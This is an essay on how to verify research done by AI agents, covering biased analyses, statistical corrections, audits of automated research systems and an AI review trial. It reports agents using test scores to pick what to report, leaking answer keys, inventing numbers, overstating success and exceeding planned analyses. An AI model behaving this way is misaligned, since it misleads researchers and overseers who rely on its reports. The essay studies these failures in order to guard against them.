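Selection is harder to see when the agents' choices are all reasonable. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Half of the agents were told in a short paragraph that they held pro-immigration views, and the other half that they held anti-immigration views. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

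The two groups of agents tended to reach opposite conclusions, and the gap between them was 72% as wide as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. It was close to zero in the first round, then grew as the agents decided what to try next and again when they picked a final model. Scrambling the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes shrank the gap but didn't eliminate it. Yet AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the reports across this and three other questions, and in a sample of 40 analyses, 78% were passed by most of the human experts who read them. Reviewers who see only the chosen model can't tell what the agent left out.

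Bertran and colleagues had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when they encouraged the agents to look for support than when they called the hypothesis implausible. Only calling it plausible made much less difference. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected 57% of the analyses by the most strongly encouraged agents, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

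Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues studied the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* and found less cause for concern. Giving agents prior views didn't meaningfully change their estimates, which mostly resembled those of human teams. Telling Claude Code to confirm the hypothesis changed its written conclusions much more than its numbers. Miao's result may differ because those agents had to pick one model from 100, which leaves far more room for a preference to affect the result than reporting every model does.

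A team also can't assume that agents will find the right answer through discussion. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about ten years of stock-market trading. On trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents copied those reports. Agreement among agents therefore adds little evidence if they can see one another's results.

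### Safeguards and their costs

The cheapest safeguard comes before the first run. The team writes down the hypothesis, the outcome, the data it will exclude, the test and the number of runs. The simulated employment programme shows how much this is worth. In further simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues gave the programme a real effect on employment and compared several ways of testing for it:

| Test | Significant with no effect | Significant with a 6.2-point effect | Significant with a 9.6-point effect |
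|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own p-value | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Plan fixed in advance | 5% (by design) | 79% | 99% |
| Agent's analysis, run on new data | 4–6% | 68% | 98% |
| Correction by replaying the agent | 2% | 50% | 88% |

The fixed plan detects the most real effects among the methods that keep false positives near 5% or lower. It takes a few hours of thought and limits the team's freedom, since they have to test any unexpected pattern separately later. It also depends on the team knowing which outcome to plan for.

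Agents may not keep to the plan. In Alizadeh's study, Claude Code planned about 20 models per run but fitted 53, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fitted about as many as it had planned. Human teams also exceeded their plans. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four research projects. In one, an agent hit a time limit and replaced the method under study with a simpler one. The team should therefore put the main test in a file that the agent can't edit and label everything else as exploratory.

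Registering a plan also does not prevent false findings if the researcher has already seen the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) considers studies in which a language model produces the data, for example by judging from food diaries whether people ate less. A researcher can run such a study in full before registering a plan for it. The paper proposes registering the plan for a language model that has not been released yet.

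The next step is to log every run, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned, because otherwise nobody knows how many tests to correct for. Software should write the log automatically, since an agent's own summary may leave things out. Storing the log costs very little. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for an agent to fit and record 100 models. Reading the log takes more work, and a form with fixed boxes makes it quicker but misses things. In *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the analyses in Bertran's study fell outside the fixed list of choices. The log should therefore include the code as well.

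With the number of tests known, the team can correct for it. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 1,000 tests need a p-value below 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/*m*, and accepts that result and all those above it. Applied to the 1,000 ideas of which 50 are right, the methods give roughly these results:

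| Method | True findings | False findings | Share true | Extra experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40 | 48 | 46% | 0 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | Almost none | 99% | 0 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 14 | 1 | 95% | 0 |
| No correction, then repeat each positive | 32 | 2 | 93% | 88 |

Both corrections take almost no computation but miss most of the true findings. Under Bonferroni, each of the 1,000 tests would need about three times as much data to regain 80% power. Bonferroni makes sense when a single false claim would do serious harm, and Benjamini-Hochberg when the team wants a list of leads that are mostly right. The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers tests that are independent or positively related, but an agent's overlapping analyses of one dataset may be neither.

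If repeating an experiment is cheap, collecting fresh data (the last row) is clearly the best choice. Fresh data also give a valid test even if nobody knows how the agent arrived at its idea. But they can be expensive to collect. For the employment programme, a team would have to recruit another 2,000 people. A team can instead set aside half of its existing data at the start, but a test with 80% power on all the data has only about 51% on half.

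When no new data exist, Gunsilius and colleagues suggest replaying the agent. They run it again on many random subsamples and compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks at least as good as the original and when it looks worse. If those rates are *a*₁ and *a*₀, and the original p-value is *u*, the corrected value is

*u* × *a*₁ / (*u* × *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) × *a*₀)

In one set of simulations, agents chose the same analysis again in 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. At those rates, the correction raises a p-value of 0.02 to 0.40. It takes hundreds of agent runs for each finding and, as the first table shows, misses many real effects. It also works badly for very open requests, because the agent may never choose the same analysis twice. The correction can help rescue a study that had no plan, but researchers should still plan their studies in advance.

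For computer experiments with a random element, the last step is to repeat the winner with new seeds. The team should run the old and new versions equally often on the same type of chip, and exclude the score that led them to pick the winner. On the autoresearch task, four runs of each version are enough to put a gain of 0.001 about two standard errors above zero. Those eight runs take 40 minutes of GPU time and cost little more than a dollar, but for a model that takes a week to train, the same check would take eight weeks of computing. New seeds only guard against luck in training, so if the agent has overfitted the test set, the winner will keep its advantage under every seed.

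### Whether agents could be more careful than people

Miao and colleagues argue that agents make selective analysis both easier to do and easier to detect. Human researchers rarely record every model they fit and discard, whereas software can save each step an agent takes. Agents can also rerun an analysis hundreds of times, and the figures above suggest that repetition is the most effective safeguard when experiments are cheap.

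Agents can also check what people have published. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the defensible choices in a published paper and another discard the invalid ones before anyone saw a result. The agents then ran every remaining combination, which cost tens of dollars per paper. Across ten papers, the share of valid versions in which the main conclusion stayed significant ranged from zero, in two papers, to 78%. Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by human teams with thousands by agents, and 13.5% of the human results fell among the most extreme 5% of what the agents' analyses would produce. They see this as consistent with selective reporting by people. That is plausible, but if most agents make the same poor choice, a specialist who avoids it will also get a result that looks extreme.

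The argument is right about what agents make possible, but whether it happens depends on the people who run them. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the researcher doesn't rewrite the request after seeing the results, because software can replay an agent but not a person. Someone can start an agent five times, delete four sessions, and publish the fifth with a complete log. The laboratory can prevent this by having its server number every session that accesses the data and keep the records where the researcher can't delete them, but someone working alone on a laptop has no such server.

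## Checking the work that agents hand back

Statistical safeguards don't help when a script has looked up the answers or when no program ever computed the number in the abstract. Someone has to check the work itself to find such errors, and some checks take much more effort than others.

| Check | Usual cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Minutes of computing, once the proof is in a formal language | Any gap in the logic | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
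| Re-running the code | About as much computing as the original run | Invented numbers, missing files | Code that runs but does the wrong thing |
| Reading the trace | Cents for an AI, hours for a person | Discarded runs, swapped data, choices made after seeing the results | Wrong assumptions, anything the log omits |
| Expert judgement | Hours or days of scarce time | Impossible results, conclusions that go beyond the data | Invented data that look plausible, bugs in long programs |
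| Independent replication | Weeks to years | Flukes, faked data, steps nobody wrote down | Errors that both teams make |

The order can change from case to case. Re-running a model that took a month to train costs far more than an expert's afternoon.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof checker such as Lean is the most reliable check in the table, but it shows only whether the formal statement is true.

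Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the major proofs of autumn 2026, exists only in Lean. The hypothesis states where a family of functions, which describe how prime numbers are distributed, equal zero. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, reports that nobody understands the proof yet. In late November three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to make the proof readable and study the new mathematics in it. Others can build on the result, but nobody can yet explain why it is true or tell whether the same method would solve other problems.

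A Lean proof can also establish something slightly different from what the paper states. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications, and mathematicians have long sought the lowest possible exponent. A preprint that OpenAI posted on 24 November gives it as exactly 9/4. Torres points out that the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the paper's theorem allows it. A person had to compare the two statements to find this gap. It is probably easy to close, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such calculations without adding much computation.

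*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Someone who receives a computer-checked proof should therefore read the final statement and its definitions, and list the axioms the proof relies on. This is far less work than reading the proof, but the work grows with the number of proofs. A month after the Navier–Stokes manuscript, while mathematicians were still working through it, OpenAI released more than 700 other manuscripts on 372 families of problems. These were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

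### Running the code again

Most research has no proof to check, but a computer experiment has code that someone can rerun. Rerunning the code catches invented results. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce published physics papers, found that agents often understood a method well but still got the numbers wrong, and sometimes reported plausible figures they had never computed.

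A write-up is easier to check when every number in it has a known origin. Zhang's research plug-in for Claude Code matches each table, figure and statistic in a manuscript to the script that produced it. It flags any result that the text mentions but no file contains, and any file that the text never mentions. The second flag may be more useful, because an unmentioned file may hold a result that the agent left out on purpose.

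Re-running code won't catch a mistake that it makes every time. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to model tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, trapped in a damaged material. Heating the material repairs some of the damage and releases tritium. The published paper the agent worked from left out the term for this, so the agent did too, and the program overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. The code ran perfectly, and automated checks alone didn't reveal the omission. Finding it took sceptical human review and extensive testing. In another case, an agent asked to read measurements off a published graph made some of them up.

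Agents usually write tests for their own code, but Alimena warns that those tests can fail for the same reason as the code. An agent that doesn't know about heating won't test for it. Alimena recommends at least one independent check, such as comparing the results with a trusted older program or with a special case that has a known answer. For the tritium program, someone could have raised the simulated temperature and checked whether the amount of trapped tritium fell.

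### Faults that show only in the code and logs

An agent's final paper is a poor guide to whether its research is sound. Two audits of automated research systems illustrate why.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave The AI Scientist a simple program that recommends films and asked it for ways to save energy. It had 12 ideas, ten of its own and two from the researchers. It rated all 12 as novel, though several were well-known techniques. Five of the experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, at about $6 each, and four contained wrong or invented numbers.

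Some faults were obvious in the text, such as a section that consisted of the words "Conclusions Here", but others were harder to spot. One experiment compared a new way of testing models with the standard way. The system's plan was to try four values of a setting, but its code left the setting at 2 throughout and never reran the standard method. The new method then appeared to perform better, which its design makes impossible. A reader who knew the method might have become suspicious, but would have had to read the code to find out what had happened.

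The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it gave reasons such as the small dataset and missed the serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four that human reviewers had accepted. Because it rejected 16 of the 17 papers, a rejection gives almost no information about a paper's quality.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested a later version, The AI Scientist v2, and another system called Agent Laboratory. They invented a puzzle so that it could not have been in either system's training data. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others. The researchers looked for four kinds of fault.

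For the first, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets to test their method on. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

To find out whether the systems trained on the test data, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that hadn't trained on them could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, and the code showed that it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it.

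Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately reported the more flattering of two measures, although the order of the measures in the instructions affected which one they reported. The last test was more worrying. Each system had five candidate experiments, ranked by how well they did in training and validation. The researchers then swapped the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best one. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate before the swap but picked it 49% of the time afterwards, which shows that it was using the test results to choose what to report.

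Finally, Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects for each kind of fault. Half had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Auditor correct, paper alone | Auditor correct, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
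| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, but that is less useful than it sounds, because it caught 78% of the faulty projects and also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 projects in 1,000 were faulty, it would flag 78 of those and 270 sound ones, so a person would have to review about 350 projects to find the 78.

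Both audits used models that are now old, and current agents probably fail less often. The auditor was an old model too. But even with newer models, a reader has no way to detect a data substitution that the paper omits.

### What an expert and a second team add

Agents tend to overstate their results. Trehan and Chopra found that agents declared success despite obvious failures, one of several recurring problems in their four research projects. Someone who knows the subject notices when a result is implausibly good, when a method can't do what the agent says it did, or when the agent has mistaken a broken instrument for a discovery.

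An expert may also recognize that a result has been found before, which matters because AI literature searches miss a lot. Torres reports that the sociologist René Bekkers tested whether 15 AI search tools could find 48 known replication studies about charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all 15 together found half. An agent's assurance that nobody has tried an idea before is therefore weak evidence.

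Experts are bad at catching problems in what they can't see. In the study of immigration and the welfare state, most experts passed analyses that agents had selected from 100 models. An expert's time is therefore best spent on the assumptions and the conclusion, after checks that take less effort confirm that the numbers are real.

Independent replication tests the finding itself, but it is rare in automated research. Nine of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined ran the whole research cycle without people. Seven of those only mechanically reran their own work, and an eighth claimed success without an outside check. The ninth was the only one with external validation, and it was built before language models.

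A laboratory could ask a second group of agents to repeat a study from its written description. Getting the same answer with their own code would be useful evidence for the result, but if they fail, they may have made the mistake themselves, as the physics test suggests.

### 936 agents reviewing one another

The twelve-week trial that Maier described is the largest test so far of using agents to check work. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led its preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which came out in November 2026. The people in the 35 laboratories were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents did those tasks and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they set up themselves.

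The agents kept good records. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 agents publicly corrected themselves a total of 32 times, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents reported that their main hypothesis was right in only 22.6% of the studies, which suggests that they weren't hiding failures. They also had little reason to, because the trial gave negative results as much credit as positive ones.

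In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Most referees read only the text. When their credit ran out for a while, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
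- a prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on the corrected versions. The referees raised the flaw in 11 of the 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. The authors had disclosed the limitation in the corrected versions, and the referees, in the editor's words, "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An objection from such a referee is therefore little evidence that a paper is flawed.

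The referees' criticisms became useful once a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor who acted only on the major criticisms would have missed nearly a quarter of those that overturned the conclusion.

The agents were much weaker at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A statistician would catch the first mistake and an engineer the second without running any experiments.

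### Few new ideas

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) described the trial as showing that AI agents produce more rigorous research than people, but far fewer new concepts. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints by people. On a ten-point scale, they rated the agents' papers 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. The claim about rigour needs qualifying, because the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from those by people.

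The judges also read only text. Elsewhere in the trial, all 21 set-ups with text-only AI judges failed a basic test that used papers with scrambled words, so the rigour and novelty scores deserve little weight.

A second comparison gives stronger evidence on novelty. The agents' most common subject was continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers that people had published at major conferences.

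| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, measure, benchmark or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the best existing method | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a small test they had built and went no further. Comparing these studies with conference papers is somewhat unfair, because conferences select for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies. But selection alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 70 percentage points. The agents' lack of ideas matters less to a team that wants them to check work, because recomputing a number doesn't require new ideas.

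### When AI checkers share the author's errors

AI checkers are most useful for tedious comparisons. Torres cites an example from the political scientist Carlisle Rainey, in which a paper specifies a variance of 2 but its code treats the 2 as a standard deviation. Human reviewers routinely miss such mismatches, and an agent can look for them in every file.

Reviewing agents are least useful when they share the author's mistaken assumptions. About two thirds of the agents in the trial ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents built on the same family of models had the same blind spots. Torres describes a similar problem in a protein design competition, where one team used separate agents to coordinate, carry out and review the work. The reviewer helped, but it shared assumptions with the other agents, so it couldn't guarantee that the work was correct.

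Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of faults. A second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would miss 30% of those, leaving 9%. But if half of the missed faults come from a blind spot that every copy of the model shares, a second copy leaves about 18%, and even a hundred copies leave 15%. A laboratory therefore gains more from adding one different reviewer than from adding many copies of the same one. It can use a model from another company, withhold the original agent's conclusions from the reviewer, or have the reviewer write its own script to analyze the raw data. The last option is the most reliable, because running the script produces evidence that neither model supplied.

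The laboratory should also test the checker before relying on it. The laboratory can plant known faults in some finished runs, mix those runs with repaired versions of the same runs, and count the faults the checker finds and its false alarms. Testing the referees only on broken drafts would have made the agents' journal look effective.

### Verification debt

Researchers seldom check everything before moving on. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term verification debt for the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. An untested idea in a notebook becomes a debt only when someone designs an experiment around it or uses it to support another claim. The idea may well be right, but the later work depends on something nobody has examined.

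The risk from unchecked work grows quickly when agents build on one another's results. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it has only about a 60% chance of being right. With that many steps, it also takes longer to trace where each one came from.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map of the project that links its questions, claims, sources, assumptions and tests. Each entry records whether it came from a person or an AI, who has to check it, and whether they have. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, the team can find everything that depends on it. At certain points, which they call decision gates, a named person must either complete the outstanding checks or explicitly accept that they haven't been done. In the drug search, a sensible gate would come just before buying the 50 molecules, since the team can't get the money back.

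They haven't tested the proposal, and the map could become another document that nobody has time to maintain. They suggest letting agents draft it, which would save effort but add one more thing to check. A small team might get most of the benefit from listing the unchecked claims behind its next expensive decision.

### How well people understand work they delegated

Checking the backlog requires someone who can understand the work. In Zhang's view, checking work takes as much expertise as producing it. This leads to a stronger claim, that people who took no part in the work can't verify it. Experiments with programmers support a weaker version of that claim.

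Alimena reports a 2026 crossover experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers each worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median completeness of their programs more than doubled, but the median share of correct answers to technical questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. That loss is real but modest given how much more work they finished. However, the participants had prompted the AI and fitted its output together themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well people who weren't involved would understand the code.

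*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) included code that participants had never seen. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short program by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking | Share of reported errors that were false alarms |
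|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The strong claim that outsiders can't verify work is therefore wrong, at least for short programs with a clear description, since they found two thirds of the errors. But they took twice as long as they did on their own code and missed almost three times as many errors. The claim may be closer to the truth for an agent's analysis that runs to several thousand lines of code, where an outsider first has to work out what the code is for.

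AI still saved time overall. Writing the program took about 14½ minutes with the chatbot and 24½ without, while looking for errors took half a minute longer with it. But the share of errors that participants missed rose from 11.5% to 20%, and they didn't test the AI's code more thoroughly. More than half of them rated their understanding of both programs equally, and people who don't notice that they understand the AI's code less have no reason to check it more.

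People who wrote the code themselves had an advantage partly because they remembered it. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs, and for 34% of the errors they found in programs produced with AI. Everyone searched for errors in the same session as the programming, so the advantage of having written the code probably shrinks over the following months.

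Agents may reduce understanding more than chatbots do, because they leave people less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent remembered much less about their code and what its parts were for than those who used a chatbot.

It is less clear whether people also lose skills permanently, since most of these experiments test understanding within hours. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, but note that this doesn't establish a lasting loss. How people use AI seems to matter. Alimena cites a seven-week randomised study of 124 students in which those who used AI in a structured way learned more about programming logic than those who used it without guidance.

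Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who could store information outside their heads remembered less of it, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew a memory test was coming. So one easy remedy is for a supervisor to tell a student at the start that she will have to explain the agent's analysis to the group without notes.

### How many runs to check

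Nobody can examine 300 runs closely, so a team has to choose which ones to check. If a share *p* of the runs is faulty and the team checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty run is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula that gives the chance of at least one working protein design. If 5% of runs are faulty, 20 checks give a 64% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance takes 59 checks.

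| Share of runs that are faulty | Chance that 20 checks find a fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |

The formula assumes a very large number of runs. With 300 runs, of which 15 are faulty, 54 checks are enough. If each check takes half an hour, that is 27 hours of work, compared with 150 hours to check every run.

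The calculation also assumes that the person checking recognises every fault in the runs she checks. If she recognises only two thirds of them, as people did in code they had never seen, she has about a 50% chance of finding a fault in 20 checks and needs about 88 checks for a 95% chance. Training her to check more carefully could save more time than hiring someone to check more runs.

The team should choose the sample with a random number generator, since people tend to pick runs that look odd. It should also check every result it plans to publish or build on. Faults such as leaked answers raise the score, so they are more common among the best results.

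An AI auditor can help the team find more faulty runs with the same amount of checking. At the hit rate and false-alarm rate that Luo and colleagues measured, an auditor that screened all 300 runs would flag about 97, including 12 of the 15 faulty ones. A person who checked 97 runs at random would find about five faulty ones on average. The auditor would miss the other three, so the team still needs to check a small random sample of the runs it passed, particularly if the auditor and the agents use the same model.

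If a team checks 20 runs at random and finds one fault, the true share of faulty runs could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The team should find out what caused the fault before checking more runs at random. If the cause is a shared script, the same fault is probably in every run that used it, and an agent can list those runs in minutes.

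## Reviewing and publishing a larger volume of research

A laboratory can choose how many of its own runs to check, but journals, conferences and archives can't control how many papers they receive, and they depend mostly on volunteers to read them.

### The growth in submissions

The preprint archive arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the post that announced a new limit on submissions. Since 1 October, each person can submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at a time. arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to the journalist Frances Jones (2026) in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

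arXiv's moderators reject papers that fall below its basic standards, but they don't referee the rest. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025. It nearly tripled its reviewing committee, to over 28,000 people (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). Submissions to NeurIPS, another AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Reviewers are also hard to recruit. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review the 477 proposals for its 2026 workshops and recruited 353 of them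 (NeurIPS, 2026). Google DeepMind says scientists are also using AI to write more and more grant applications, but gives no figures.

### How far AI explains the growth

Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, and by about 40% a year after that. If the earlier rate had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received 40,363, which is roughly 15,700 more than the old trend predicted. This excess makes up 39% of the month's papers.

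AI could have caused this by helping researchers write papers faster or by attracting more researchers to study it. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, which fits either explanation. Boboris also reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open archives. This suggests that researchers are using AI to write faster, since a popular subject would mostly bring in more authors.

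Help with writing probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors on arXiv posted 36% more papers after adopting AI. If every author had adopted it since September 2024, and AI caused the whole 36%, that increase together with the old trend would give about 33,600 papers, 6,800 fewer than the actual number. The rest would have to come from additional authors or from newer tools that do more than help with prose.

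arXiv counts papers, not experiments, and the two can grow at very different rates. The 910 experiments that one agent ran on 16 GPUs would fit in a single paper. On the other hand, arXiv's moderators report more "salami papers", where researchers slice one study into several articles, and these add papers without adding experiments. In computing, experiments have probably grown faster than papers, because an agent can run hundreds overnight. At the laboratory bench it may well be the reverse, since AI speeds up writing more than it speeds up cell cultures. Both are guesses from what the tools can do, because submission figures can't settle the question.

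### Reviewing as a queue

Suppose a journal's reviewers can handle 100 papers a month and 105 arrive, so the backlog grows by five papers a month. After a year, 60 papers are waiting, and a new one waits 18 days before review starts. After five years, 300 papers are waiting and the delay is three months. The delay will keep growing for as long as submissions exceed capacity. If submissions instead started at 100 a month and grew by 40% a year, as arXiv's have, about 1,020 papers would be waiting after two years, and the delay would be ten months.

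Adding just enough reviewers to match the arrivals stops the delay from growing but doesn't remove it. With 300 papers waiting, a journal that raises its capacity to match arrivals of 105 a month will keep a delay of almost three months. If it raises its capacity to 110, clearing the backlog will take five years.

Delays also appear before submissions reach capacity, because papers arrive unevenly and reviewers can't use a quiet week to read papers that nobody has sent yet. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and reviewing times, the average time from submission to decision is

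1/(capacity − arrivals)

In a simple queueing model with capacity to review 100 papers a month, the average time from submission to completed review is three days when 90 papers arrive each month and 15 days when 98 arrive.

Rejected papers add to the load because authors often resubmit them. If a share *r* of papers comes back after each review, *n* new papers require *n*/(1 − *r*) reviews. With *r* at 40%, 60 new papers a month fill the journal's capacity of 100 reviews, and 63 would require 105. Hurried reviewing can make this worse by making decisions less consistent. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) cites a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. When decisions vary that much, authors have good reason to resubmit a rejected paper.

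A conference has a fixed date, so it can't let a backlog of submissions grow. Instead, it gives each reviewer more papers, recruits less experienced reviewers or allows less time for reviewing, which affects the quality of the reviews.

### AI feedback before review

Authors who find their own mistakes before submitting leave fewer for reviewers to find. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether authors respond to AI feedback, using 31,020 arXiv preprints first posted between January and June 2024. The researchers randomly selected half of the papers and emailed their authors a private link to comments from an AI, suggested titles and a grammar check. They sent nothing to authors in the other half.

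Over the next month, the papers with feedback had 12.55% more revisions, an increase of 0.005 per paper from a base of about 0.04. That is about 78 extra revisions across the 15,542 papers with feedback.

The effect was strongest among less established authors. Revisions rose by 18.9% among early-career authors and by 20.2% among those with a low h-index, a measure based on how often other researchers cite someone's papers. They rose by 19.9% for papers from places where English isn't an official language. Among more established authors and those in English-speaking countries, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern is consistent with AI comments helping most where people have few colleagues to ask. But a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

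The trial shows that authors reacted to the email, but Wang and colleagues measured this by counting revisions and sorting the changes by type, which can't show whether the revisions fixed errors or introduced new ones. Some authors may also have treated the email as a reminder to upload changes they had already made. The average effect includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments is probably larger.

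Authors report bigger changes when they have asked for the feedback. Before the January 2026 deadline of ICML, another AI conference, Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 draft papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 35.4% of respondents with theoretical papers said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among respondents with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. These figures come from 869 survey replies with no control group, and the tool's makers wrote the report with the conference's chairs. Still, authors who spent more than an hour fixing a gap had probably found a real problem.

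### AI help for reviewers

ICLR, also an AI conference, ran a randomised trial on 44,831 reviews of papers submitted for its 2025 meeting. Thakkar and colleagues had an AI system read about half of the reviews. It commented on vague or unprofessional remarks and on questions already answered in the paper. It didn't add criticisms of its own, and reviewers could ignore its comments. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% updated their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Machine learning researchers who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews clearer and more informative than the originals.

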